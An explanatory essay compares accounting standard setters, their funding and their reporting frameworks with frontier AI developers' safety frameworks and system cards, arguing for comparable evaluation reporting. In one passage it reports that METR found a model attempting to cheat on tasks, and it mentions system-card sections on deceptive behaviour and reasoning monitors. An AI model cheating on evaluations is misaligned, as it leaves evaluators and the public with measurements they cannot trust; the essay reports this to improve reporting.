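# Accounting standard setters and machine-readable filings as models for comparable AI safety reports

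## How financial reporting rules are made, and what AI developers publish today

Companies use financial reports to tell investors, lenders and the public what they earn, own and owe. Readers can compare one company's reports with another's largely because a separate body, called a standard setter, decides what the reports must contain and how to measure it. Listed companies file the results in a format that computers can read. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now publish reports on the severe harm their models could cause and the safeguards against it, but each developer largely decides for itself what to report and how. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) called for an AI equivalent of accounting rules, maintained by an independent body.

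### Who does what in finance

In the United States, four parties share the work of financial reporting. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $300,000 and collects the money on the first day. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the standard setter, has written a rule that spreads such revenue over the period of the service. The company, called the preparer, applies the rule and reports about $100,000 for the first year. Without the rule, a competitor with an identical contract could report the whole $300,000 at once and look three times as large. An outside audit firm checks the contract and the reported amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator, requires listed companies to file their reports and can act against a company whose figures are false.

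The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for how auditors check companies' accounts, while the FASB sets the standards for the accounts themselves. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The board also registers and inspects audit firms. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes a system in which private bodies lead the writing of standards and regulators contribute and oversee. The agency acknowledged criticism of this structure but judged it relatively effective.

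Accounting standards need enough detail to make companies' reports comparable. O'Reilly asks readers to imagine a standard that told companies only to reflect their true financial condition. Each company could comply in its own way, and a reader would learn little from comparing two reports.

### Three boards, and the committee that came before them

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) began work in 1973. It writes generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules for companies and not-for-profit organisations in the United States. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) replaced an earlier international committee in 2001 and writes the IFRS Accounting Standards that most other countries use. Its sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), began in 2021 and writes standards for what companies disclose about climate and other sustainability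 matters.

Before 1973, American accountants set financial reporting rules through committees of their own profession. The last of these committees, the Accounting Principles Board, was formed in 1959 and had 18 members by 1972. All of them belonged to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, served without pay and kept their outside jobs. In the late 1960s, a wave of mergers, a boom in new share issues and increasingly inventive business practices led to heavy criticism of company accounts, much of it directed at the board. In 1971 the Institute responded by appointing seven people, led by the lawyer and former SEC commissioner Francis Wheat, to work out how to get better results faster.

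*Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (Wheat, Biegler and colleagues, 1972) found four faults with the board, three of which arose because its members had other jobs. Outsiders would go on doubting whether part-time volunteers were free of pressure from their clients. The members could not give urgent problems their continuous attention, and they could not direct the board's research firmly enough. The fourth fault was that the board drew on a single professional body, whose eligible members all held the same certificate, so its range of skills was too narrow.

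Wheat and colleagues proposed a board of seven salaried, full-time members with no other business affiliations, serving five-year terms renewable once. Four would come from public accounting practice, and the other three would need long experience of financial reporting but not an accounting certificate. A standard would need five of the seven votes, and the board would do as much of its work as possible in public. A separate foundation would appoint the members and raise the money. The word "standards" in the FASB's name also comes from this study, because the group thought that many of the old board's opinions had little to do with principles in the ordinary sense. The accountants' own Institute had commissioned the work and stood to lose direct control of the rules, so the diagnosis was hard to dismiss as an outsider's attack. The new structure followed the recommendations in substance,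 according to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973 - present)*.

### How a private body's rules become binding

The SEC has authority over listed companies' accounts under securities laws that date from the 1930s, but it has chosen to rely on a private body, the FASB, to draft the rules. The FASB itself cannot fine a company or compel it to do anything. Wheat and colleagues had considered whether a government agency should write the rules and preferred the private sector, subject to SEC review. In December 1973 the SEC announced that it would treat the FASB's pronouncements as authoritative, reasoning that private expertise and resources would benefit investors.

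For almost thirty years that policy was the whole of the legal basis. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act then set out tests that a standard setter must pass before the SEC may recognise its rules as "generally accepted":

- It is a private entity, with funding of the kind that the Act lays down.
- It has trustees who serve the public interest, and most of them have had no tie to an accounting firm for at least two years.
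- It can deal promptly, by majority vote, with new accounting problems and changing business practices.
- It considers the need to keep its standards current, and how far agreement with international standards would serve the public and protect investors.

The SEC must also find that the body can make financial reporting more accurate and better protect investors. In April 2003 the SEC (2003) concluded that the FASB and its parent foundation met the tests. Companies that file accounts with the SEC must therefore follow the FASB's standards unless the SEC directs otherwise.

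The FASB works independently, but the SEC could overrule or replace it. The SEC kept the authority to write accounting rules itself, said it would keep monitoring whether the FASB still qualifies, and noted that the Act does not limit how many private bodies it may recognise. In the same document, it promised not to dictate the direction or outcome of particular FASB projects, so long as the conclusions serve investor protection, and said it had rarely refused FASB standards.

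Each country decides under its own law whether to adopt the IASB's IFRS standards and for which companies. The European Union, for instance, passed a regulation in 2002 that requires listed companies to use them in their group accounts. Likewise, the ISSB's standards bind companies only where national law or regulation adopts them.

XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format in which companies label each reported fact with a term from a shared dictionary. Software can then extract revenue figures from thousands of companies' filings without anyone retyping them.

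### What frontier AI developers publish

A frontier safety framework states in advance how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes how the company tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI rates models in each area on a scale that includes "High" and, above it, "Critical". A framework resembles a company's accounting policies more than its accounts, because it describes how the company intends to judge a model, and the judgement itself appears in another document.

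That other document is the safety report on a particular model, which developers usually call a system card. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the risks of one family of models. These documents are long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment under the Preparedness Framework starts on page 71. Earlier pages cover topics such as resistance to users' attempts to get round the model's restrictions, answers to health questions, false statements, deceptive behaviour, and how well monitors can detect problems from the model's reasoning.

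Developers decide most of what these documents contain, although the law has started to require that they publish them. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to issue a report before they release a new model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the report must summarise the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions and give the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The law sets these topics, but developers still choose which tests to run, where to set the thresholds and what scale to use. Brookings leaves open whether the reports will be informative or drift toward boilerplate.

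Of the four jobs in finance, frontier AI has a preparer and the beginnings of an enforcer, since California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Astra card also includes evaluations by two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety organisation Apollo Research. These groups test the model, whereas an auditor confirms that a report follows the rules, and nobody has written a common set of rules for system cards.

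### Two reports on one risk

In September 2026, two developers published safety reports two days apart, and both addressed the risk that a model could help people break into computer systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated September 3, rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, explained that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without human direction.

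The other report is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version for general use. In the executive summary, Anthropic ranks the model's cyber abilities as the strongest of any model it has made but doesn't specify their level.

In their headline judgements, OpenAI measures Astra against a fixed description of what a model can do, while Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with its own earlier models. Readers of the two summaries therefore cannot tell whether Mythos 5.1 would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition, or which model is more dangerous.

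The companies have some tests in common. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of how well a model can exploit software flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Both tests also appear in Anthropic's card. Shared tests make the companies' results easier to compare, but not fully comparable. A perfect score means that the test has no questions hard enough for the model, so two models that both reach 100% may still differ a good deal. The ExploitGym figure is more informative, but a reader can compare it with another developer's only if both gave their models the same tools, time and number of attempts, with the same safeguards on or off. No outside rule sets those conditions, and no common rule converts scores into risk levels. OpenAI decides for itself what evidence amounts to Critical.

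The companies' judgements on AI research also measure different things. In November OpenAI rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Anthropic's September summary gives the risk from AI research and development as "low". OpenAI's rating describes a capability and Anthropic's describes a risk, so both could be true of the same model if its developer supervised it closely enough. A hurried reader would still think OpenAI's model was more dangerous. Gross and net figures can cause similar confusion in accounting, where rules prescribe where each must appear.

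The companies' biology thresholds come closer to matching. Anthropic reports that its model has reached a threshold it calls CB-1 but not the higher CB-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. Both companies have at least a lower and an upper threshold, but a reader can match them only by comparing their definitions clause by clause.

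AI developers can make their own versions of a public measure. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, the day after publication to distinguish its "internal fork" of the index from the public leaderboard. OpenAI appears to have its own version, since Mowshowitz's (2026) system card review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". There may be good reasons for each variant, such as the need to score models before release, but the similar names could lead readers to compare scores that may not be comparable.

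### The two questions

In comments that NTIA quotes, the accounting firm PwC recommended the financial reporting system to AI policymakers as "the gold standard". PwC sells audits, so it has an interest in whether AI safety reporting gets a rule writer of this kind. The case for a rule writer is that neither company can fix mismatches like the one between Critical and "strongest yet" alone. The most obvious difficulty is writing rules fast enough. OpenAI issued system cards in July, September and November 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ten weeks after the 5.1 models' system card. The SEC was already pressing the FASB in 2003 to finish its projects sooner, even though accounting's basic unit, money, stays the same from one year to the next.

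Anyone who wants to follow one risk across AI developers' safety reports now has to find the figures in documents that run past 70 pages, copy them out by hand and note the conditions of each test. A shared data format could remove that work and require developers to state the test conditions next to every score. It could not make terms such as Critical and "strongest yet" comparable, so its value depends on how much agreement about definitions comes with it.

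## What makes a report useful: relevance, faithful representation and comparability

Standard setters can agree on definitions more easily once they have agreed on what a report is for. The FASB and the IASB each have a conceptual framework that states the purpose of financial reports and the qualities that make them useful. The boards developed the chapter on those qualities together. They published a discussion paper in 2006 and a draft in 2008, received 321 responses in all, and issued nearly identical texts in 2010. Each board has since amended its own version.

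Both frameworks start from the purpose of a financial report, which is to help investors, lenders and other creditors decide whether to put resources into a company. The boards judge a possible rule by how well it serves that purpose.

### Two essential qualities and four helpful ones

The FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) requires information to be relevant and to faithfully represent what it claims to represent. Information is relevant if it can affect a reader's decision, either by helping the reader predict what comes next or by confirming or correcting an earlier prediction. For example, this year's revenue figure can help a reader predict next year's revenue and check last year's prediction.

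A perfectly faithful representation would be complete, neutral and free from error, though the FASB accepts that companies seldom if ever achieve this. "Free from error" does not require every figure to be exactly right. A bank cannot know how many of its borrowers will default, but its estimate is still faithful if the bank calls it an estimate, explains the method and its limits, and applies the method without mistakes.

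A useful report needs both relevance and faithful representation. The FASB gives the example of a company that receives buildings and equipment through a government grant. The company could truthfully report that they cost nothing, but a reader would learn very little about what it owns.

Four more qualities make information more useful, provided that it is already relevant and faithful:

- Comparable information lets readers see how items are alike and how they differ.
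- Verifiable information would lead knowledgeable, independent observers to broad agreement that it is faithful.
- Timely information reaches readers while they can still act on it.
- Understandable information is clear and concise enough for readers who know the field reasonably well and study the report with care.

Cost limits all of these qualities. Before requiring a disclosure, the FASB asks companies, investors, auditors and academics about its likely costs and benefits, then weighs a mixture of figures and opinion.

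The FASB calls comparability one of the most important reasons for having standards, but does not treat it as essential. A 1989 international framework had ranked it equal to relevance. The FASB argues that relevant and faithful information is useful even when it cannot be compared, while comparable information is useless if it is irrelevant and may mislead if it is unfaithful. Some respondents called the FASB's ranking arbitrary. For AI, this ranking implies that a test is not worth requiring merely because every developer can run it.

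### Comparability, uniformity and consistency

Both boards distinguish comparability from uniformity. Comparable reports show similar things as similar and different things as different, so a uniform rule that hides a real difference does not make reports more comparable. For example, a rule could make every company spread the cost of a delivery van over ten years. A courier that wears out its vans in four years and a country hotel that keeps one for twelve would then report the same yearly cost for the same van, and the courier would look more profitable than it is. Their reports would be comparable if each company spread the cost over the years it expects to use the van and disclosed that number of years.

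Consistency means using the same methods for the same items, whether from year to year or across companies. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $10 and later an identical one for $14, then sells one of them for $20. Its profit is $10 if it assumes it sold the older lamp and $6 if it assumes it sold the newer one. US rules allow either assumption. If the shop keeps to one, readers can compare its results from year to year, but they can't compare them directly with those of a shop that consistently uses the other. Similarly, Anthropic's "strongest yet" judgement of its model's cyber abilities lets readers compare the model with Anthropic's earlier ones, but not directly with other companies' models.

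### What a framework settles

A framework gives a standard setter reasons for its rules. The FASB commits to choosing the alternative that best serves the purpose of financial reporting, so people who want a rule have to argue that it would help investors and lenders.

The framework also supplies grounds for refusing. While the IASB was revising its version, governments were keen to promote long-term investment, and some stakeholders wanted special treatment for long-term investors, for instance by keeping changes in the current value of their holdings out of reported profit. The board's position, set out in the explanatory notes to the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), was that accounting standards should neither encourage nor discourage any type of investment. (The foundation is the IASB's parent body.)

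Companies can also use the framework to work out their own accounting policy when no standard covers a new kind of transaction. The framework does not override any standard. Under the IASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), the board may write a standard that departs from the framework, as long as it explains why.

Some stakeholders told the IASB that parts of its draft merely listed factors the board would consider, without examining the underlying concepts. The board replied that it needed a practical tool, and that when concepts point to more than one answer, or to conflicting answers, the framework should set out what the board has to weigh. When relevance and comparability conflict, members still have to use their judgement and vote. But they have to explain the vote in terms that critics can use against them, and an arbitrary decision is harder to explain that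 way.

The FASB and the IASB differ on caution more in wording than in substance. The FASB left conservatism out of its framework because a deliberate bias towards pessimistic figures is not neutral, and because understating assets in one year often inflates performance in later years. The IASB had agreed to the same text in 2010 but brought back "prudence" in 2018, defining it as caution under uncertainty and ruling out deliberate understatement.

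### The same qualities in a safety report

Relevance depends on whose decision the report is meant to inform. The IASB names investors, lenders and other creditors as the primary users of financial reports, and says that regulators and the wider public may also find the reports useful but are not the main audience. Nobody has made that choice for AI safety reports. A hospital choosing a model, an official deciding whether to intervene and a researcher checking a method need different information, and a standard setter would have to decide which of them to treat as the primary user.

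Tests can also lose their relevance once every new model passes them, because another pass is unlikely to change anyone's decision. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly come close to perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat all the expert human scores on its fixed question sets.

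Faithful representation can fail even when every number is correct. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. *Five Things* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it excluded the affected data. METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. If a developer had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have misled readers, because the result depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating. Under the IASB's framework, a very uncertain estimate may still be the most useful information available if the report explains the uncertainty.

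The accountants' argument about caution also applies to AI safety reports. A developer that is unsure of its model's abilities may be tempted to overstate the risk, but readers would then overestimate that model's risk relative to a competitor's, and the increase in risk with the next model would look smaller than it was. The developer can be as cautious as it likes in choosing safeguards without inflating the risk it reports.

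Whether a report is timely also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A report published on launch day can inform customers, but it is too late for anyone who might have objected to the launch. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that even safety teams inside the companies have sometimes had only hours or days to consider test results before a release.

Long system cards are harder to understand, but cutting them may not help. The FASB warns that leaving out complex matters makes a report easier to read but possibly misleading. Using the same headings in the same order across reports would do more to help a reader find one risk assessment on page 71.

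### One test, two scores

Two hypothetical developers, Larch and Osprey, run the same 100-question test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures involving viruses. Each publishes a score, and Osprey's looks more worrying.

| | Larch | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 58% | 69% |
| Prompt | Short instructions, after two weeks of trials | Long instructions with examples, after two weeks of trials |
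| Tools | None | Search of scientific papers |
| Attempts | One per question | Five per question, with credit if any answer is right |
| Human comparison | 20 virologists, who averaged 45% | 20 biology students, who averaged 30% |

The two scores are not comparable because the developers allowed different numbers of attempts. If Osprey's model has the same chance of success on every question and every attempt, it needs only a 21% chance each time to score 69% over five attempts, because 1 − 0.79⁵ ≈ 0.69. At the other extreme, the model always gets the same 69 questions right and the other 31 wrong, so the extra attempts add nothing. Osprey's score on a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 69%, and its model may be much weaker than Larch's or somewhat stronger. Disclosing the five attempts would warn readers but would not tell them the single-attempt score. A rule could require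 every developer to report the average score for one attempt, alongside any other scores it chooses to give.

Tool access also spoils the comparison, because Osprey tested a model that had access to a library. A rule against tools would make the tests uniform but less relevant, because someone planning an attack can search the scientific literature. The developers could instead report one score without tools, which would be easier to compare, and another with the best tools they could arrange, which would be closer to the real danger.

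The prompts also differ, but here disclosure is enough. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found that scores can vary considerably with the wording of a prompt. Requiring identical wording would repeat the mistake of the ten-year van, because it would favour whichever model the wording suited. Larch and Osprey each spent two weeks looking for the best prompt, so their results are comparable in this respect. If Larch had spent only an afternoon, its 58% would be a minimum, and nobody could say how much higher the model's real ability was.

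Human comparisons also need only disclosure. If Larch says that its model beat people by 13 points and Osprey says that its model beat them by 39, the choice of people still has no effect on either model's score. If both groups answered the same questions in similar conditions, a reader with both reports can compare either model with either group. This becomes impossible only if a developer claims performance "above human level" without saying which humans.

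Even a fully uniform test can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results from a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on a harder version, which requires every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after OpenAI's report. But if a standard setter had required the easier version, two different models would have looked alike. Rules on how to report a test are likely to last longer than rules on which test to run.

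### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues drafted STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how its designers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what the score is compared with, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report can earn full credit, half credit or none for each criterion. Developers get credit only for information in the report itself, not for details that appear only in the test designers' paper.

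STREAM would reveal all four differences between Larch and Osprey. Developers must describe their prompts, sampling methods and tools, and for full credit they must also state limits such as the maximum computing time. They must give a measure of statistical uncertainty and the number of test runs. If they compare the model with people, they must say how many took part, what qualifications they had, and how much time and help they got. STREAM's criteria also include which safeguards were active. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states early on that OpenAI had disabled its biological content filters for the tests. Scores without filters show what a model can do, while scores with them are closer to what an ordinary user can get from it.

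The criteria on interpretation go further than most financial rules. A developer should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how it expects the model's performance to improve over the next three to six months, and whether its staff disagreed significantly about the results. Readers can later check a published prediction against events, which gives it what accountants call confirmatory value.

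STREAM, however, mostly sets disclosure rules. It lets developers choose the summary figure they think most suitable, so Larch and Osprey could both earn full marks and their headline scores would still not be comparable. The FASB says disclosure may partly make up for a lack of comparability, and here it seems to do so only partly. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM grades only the reporting. A report on badly designed tests can meet every criterion, so a high grade does not mean that a model is safe.

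### What three reports contained

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and seven by none. The reports' accounts of individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. OpenAI's account of one biology test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and its account of another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

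For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see progress but not how capable the model had become. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of that test. None of the three developers gave a sample question, described its testing methods in full, or stated concretely what results would have led it to a different conclusion.

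All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own standard. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people grade most tests separately and by inviting the companies to object before publication. The sample is small and now old, and the researchers thought reporting was improving, but they had picked companies that already disclosed more than most. Later and much broader evidence suggests that missing details are still common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the publicly reported results it catalogued lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

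### Checking what a developer cannot publish

An auditor can verify a cash balance by counting the money, or the value of a warehouse's stock by checking the quantities and prices and redoing the sum. An outsider would need the questions, the model's answers and the methods used to get round the model's safeguards to verify a biological test in the same way. Publishing these could help an attacker, and could also spoil the test, since developers might train future models on the questions. If the developer withholds them, readers have to take the score on trust. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to reason and plan.

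STREAM offers two ways to ease the conflict. A developer can publish one sample question with the pathogen and the technique blacked out, which still shows readers the kind of task and its rough difficulty. If details are too sensitive to publish in any form, the developer can show them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. STREAM then treats the information as disclosed. Financial audits are similar, since the auditor reads confidential contracts and the public sees only the auditor's opinion.

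Such a statement falls short of what the FASB means by verifiability, which requires that different independent observers could reach a consensus, because it comes from only one institute. It may also confirm that a developer tested its model properly without showing whether a competitor used the same methods, which only someone who has seen both companies' details can judge. SecureBio comes closer by running its own tests on many companies' models, and its public dashboard of biology scores covers nine of them. But before a model's release, it depends on the developer for access, which lasted eight days for GPT-5.5.

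STREAM also lets developers withhold methods for commercial reasons, and a standard setter could be stricter about that. Accounting rules require companies to disclose some facts that their competitors would want to know, such as the profit of each main line of business. To compare Larch with Osprey, a reader mostly needs the number of attempts, the type of tools and the qualifications of the human group, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. Developers have a strong case for keeping the questions themselves and ways around the safeguards secret, but a much weaker case for withholding the other test conditions.

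## Who pays for and appoints the standard setters

Companies will resent a rule that forces them to disclose what they would rather keep private. Whether a standard setter can impose such a rule anyway depends on who funds it and who appoints its members.

A standard setter can be independent in three ways. It is independent of preparers if the companies that must follow its rules cannot cut off its funding or choose its members. It is independent of the regulator if the agency that enforces the rules cannot use appointments or the budget to steer a particular standard, and independent of legislators if politicians cannot do so either. An arrangement that secures one kind of independence may weaken another. For example, a board funded by company donations does not rely on the government for money but has to keep its donors happy, and a board funded by taxes has the reverse problem.

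### The foundation above the FASB

The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation, a private non-profit body, appoint the FASB's members, approve its budget and oversee its work, but do not vote on standards. In August 2026 they chose Hillary Salo as the board's next chair, according to Deloitte's *Hillary Salo Appointed as Chair of FASB* (2026). Her term runs from July 2027 to June 2034, more than five years past the end of the current US president's term. Because neither the president nor the SEC appoints the chair, neither can reward her with a second term.

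FASB members work full time and must cut their ties with past employers, much as Wheat and colleagues recommended in 1972. This prevents an audit firm or a company from paying someone who is voting on its own accounting. It does less to stop members from favoring a firm or company they hope to work for later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits trustees' ties to accounting firms, but no similar limit covers their ties to the companies that prepare accounts.

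### A fee that companies cannot refuse

Until 2002 the foundation funded the FASB with publication sales and donations, many of them from accounting firms and large companies. A donor who disliked a proposed standard could give less, or tell the trustees it might. Publication sales reduced that pressure because no single buyer mattered much, but they also gave the board a reason to charge people to read the rules.

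Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *§ 7219. Funding*, replaced the donations with a compulsory annual charge on listed companies, called the accounting support fee. Total fees may not exceed the board's budgeted expenses. The foundation may still earn money from other sources, such as publication sales, unless the SEC judges that a source endangers the board's independence. The foundation told the SEC that it takes no contributions from the accounting profession, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025).

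The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, also collects the FASB's fee. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies owe a share if their stock was worth more than $75 million on average over the previous year, and investment funds if they were worth more than $500 million. Each company's share is its average market value divided by the total for everyone who pays, with funds counted at a tenth of their value. For example, if the total is $70 trillion, a company worth $7 billion owes one ten-thousandth of the fee.

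For 2026 that would be about $2,900. CFO Dive (2026) reported that the fee fell 11% from $32.8 million in 2025, which leaves it at roughly $29 million. That covers a little over half of the FASB's $55.3 million budget for 2026. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million, or about $4,900 each on average.

The amounts companies pay differ widely from the average depending on their size. When the PCAOB first billed companies for its costs under a similar formula, the 1,000 largest owed 87% of the total and nearly two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

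A company can petition to correct its bill, but it cannot withhold payment because it dislikes a standard. Unpaid bills accrue interest at 6% a year after 30 days. With few exceptions, the company's auditor may not sign a clean opinion on its accounts until it has paid, and a listed company badly needs that opinion. The FASB is protected from preparers because a formula fixes the amount, a different body sends the bill, and refusing to pay harms a company far more than paying does.

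### What the SEC and Congress can still do

Under the Act, the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and must approve its budget, but only reviews the FASB's fee. In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes SEC chair Paul Atkins calling budget oversight a crucial check on the board's authority and comparing its fee to a tax. The SEC also cut that fee by 18.4%, and CFO Dive reported that some observers saw an attempt to constrain the PCAOB's enforcement work. The FASB's trustees cut its budget by a little over 1%. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that he expected no material effect on the FASB's standards.

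Reviewing the FASB's fee gives the SEC some power over it, though less than approving its budget would. Under its 2025 order, the SEC lets the FASB proceed only after finding that the fee is consistent with the Act, so a hostile commission could presumably delay that finding.

Congress also tried to limit its own control over the FASB's funding. Under section 109, the fees are not public money, and the FASB does not need Congress to vote it funds each year. But the White House budget office decided that the FASB's spending of its 2025 fee was subject to sequestration, the automatic federal spending cuts imposed by a 2011 law. Republicans in Congress have also threatened the board's budget over new rules on disclosing income taxes, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Disclosure Hub's *Fresh eyes at the SEC or kill the ISSB or else* (2025). However the board is funded, legislators can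 still threaten to overturn a standard by law, as they did over stock options.

### The IFRS Foundation lives on voluntary money

The IASB and the ISSB are part of the IFRS Foundation, whose trustees appoint the members of both boards. The trustees are also responsible for raising the foundation's money, and no national legislature can impose a compulsory worldwide fee to fund it. A Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the SEC, the European Commission and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, oversees the trustees. It approves every new trustee but does not choose the people who write the standards, so regulators have an indirect say in those appointments.

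The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports total income of £66.1 million, with £39.6 million from voluntary contributions and £26.5 million from earned revenue, mostly licences to use its standards.

| 2025 income (£ million) | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and regions, including start-up grants | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Earned revenue | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Philanthropies | under 0.1 | 6.6 |
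| Companies and others | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Total | 28.3 | 37.8 |

The first row includes a good deal of company money. In Germany, a national accounting body collects voluntary payments from companies such as Siemens, SAP and Deutsche Bank and passes them on. Pooling the payments makes each company less important to the foundation, though the annual report still names the companies. The four largest accounting firms each gave $865,652 directly, on top of licence fees. Direct gifts from all the international firms came to about 5% of the foundation's income, so losing one firm would hurt the foundation but not close it. Tata Steel, whose chief financial officer is a trustee, gave £76,205, or about 0.1% of the foundation's income. A gift of that size is unlikely to buy influence over a standard, but the FASB does not have to explain such gifts.

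Enron's collapse exposed this problem. In early 2001 the trustees of the new international board, led by the former Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker, were asking large companies, including Enron, for donations. A Senate investigation later released an email from David Duncan, who ran Enron's audit at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Duncan reported that Enron was inclined to give but wanted to know whether the money would bring it formal or informal access to the rule-making process. The email shows what Enron hoped to get, but it isn't evidence that the trustees were offering it. Still, the question was a natural one, because the same trustees raised the money and appointed the board.

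Because funding is voluntary, countries also have an incentive to let others pay. More than 140 jurisdictions use the IASB's standards, but only about a quarter of them contribute, according to *Outlook 2026* (Lugo, 2026). The foundation lost £1.6 million in 2024 and returned to a surplus of £1.3 million in 2025, after cutting its staff from 369 to 321. It will reduce each board from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028. About £8.1 million of the ISSB's start-up funding runs out at the end of 2026. The trustees want a "fair share" formula for countries' contributions, but they cannot make a country pay. The foundation's main protection against a shortfall is £49 million in reserves, enough for about nine months of spending.

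The start-up grants came with fairly visible conditions. Canada, Germany, China and Japan signed agreements to support the ISSB that include commitments about its operations and staffing in particular places. Philanthropic grants often depend on the IFRS Foundation meeting stated conditions, and several donors, such as the Sequoia Climate Foundation and the ClimateWorks Foundation, exist to work on climate change. This doesn't prove that donors shaped a standard, but critics of the ISSB can point to who pays for it, which is harder to do with a fee that every listed company owes.

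### Washington's complaint about the international boards

In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies that use IFRS standards to reconcile their accounts to US rules, partly on the understanding that the IASB would have stable funding. SEC chair Paul Atkins told an OECD meeting in Paris on September 10, 2025, that the SEC may need to review that decision if the IASB does not receive "full, stable funding", as Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* reported. In an extract published by Disclosure Hub, Atkins also told the foundation to put the IASB ahead of "specious and speculative issues" and warned against using accounting standards as a back door for political or social agendas.

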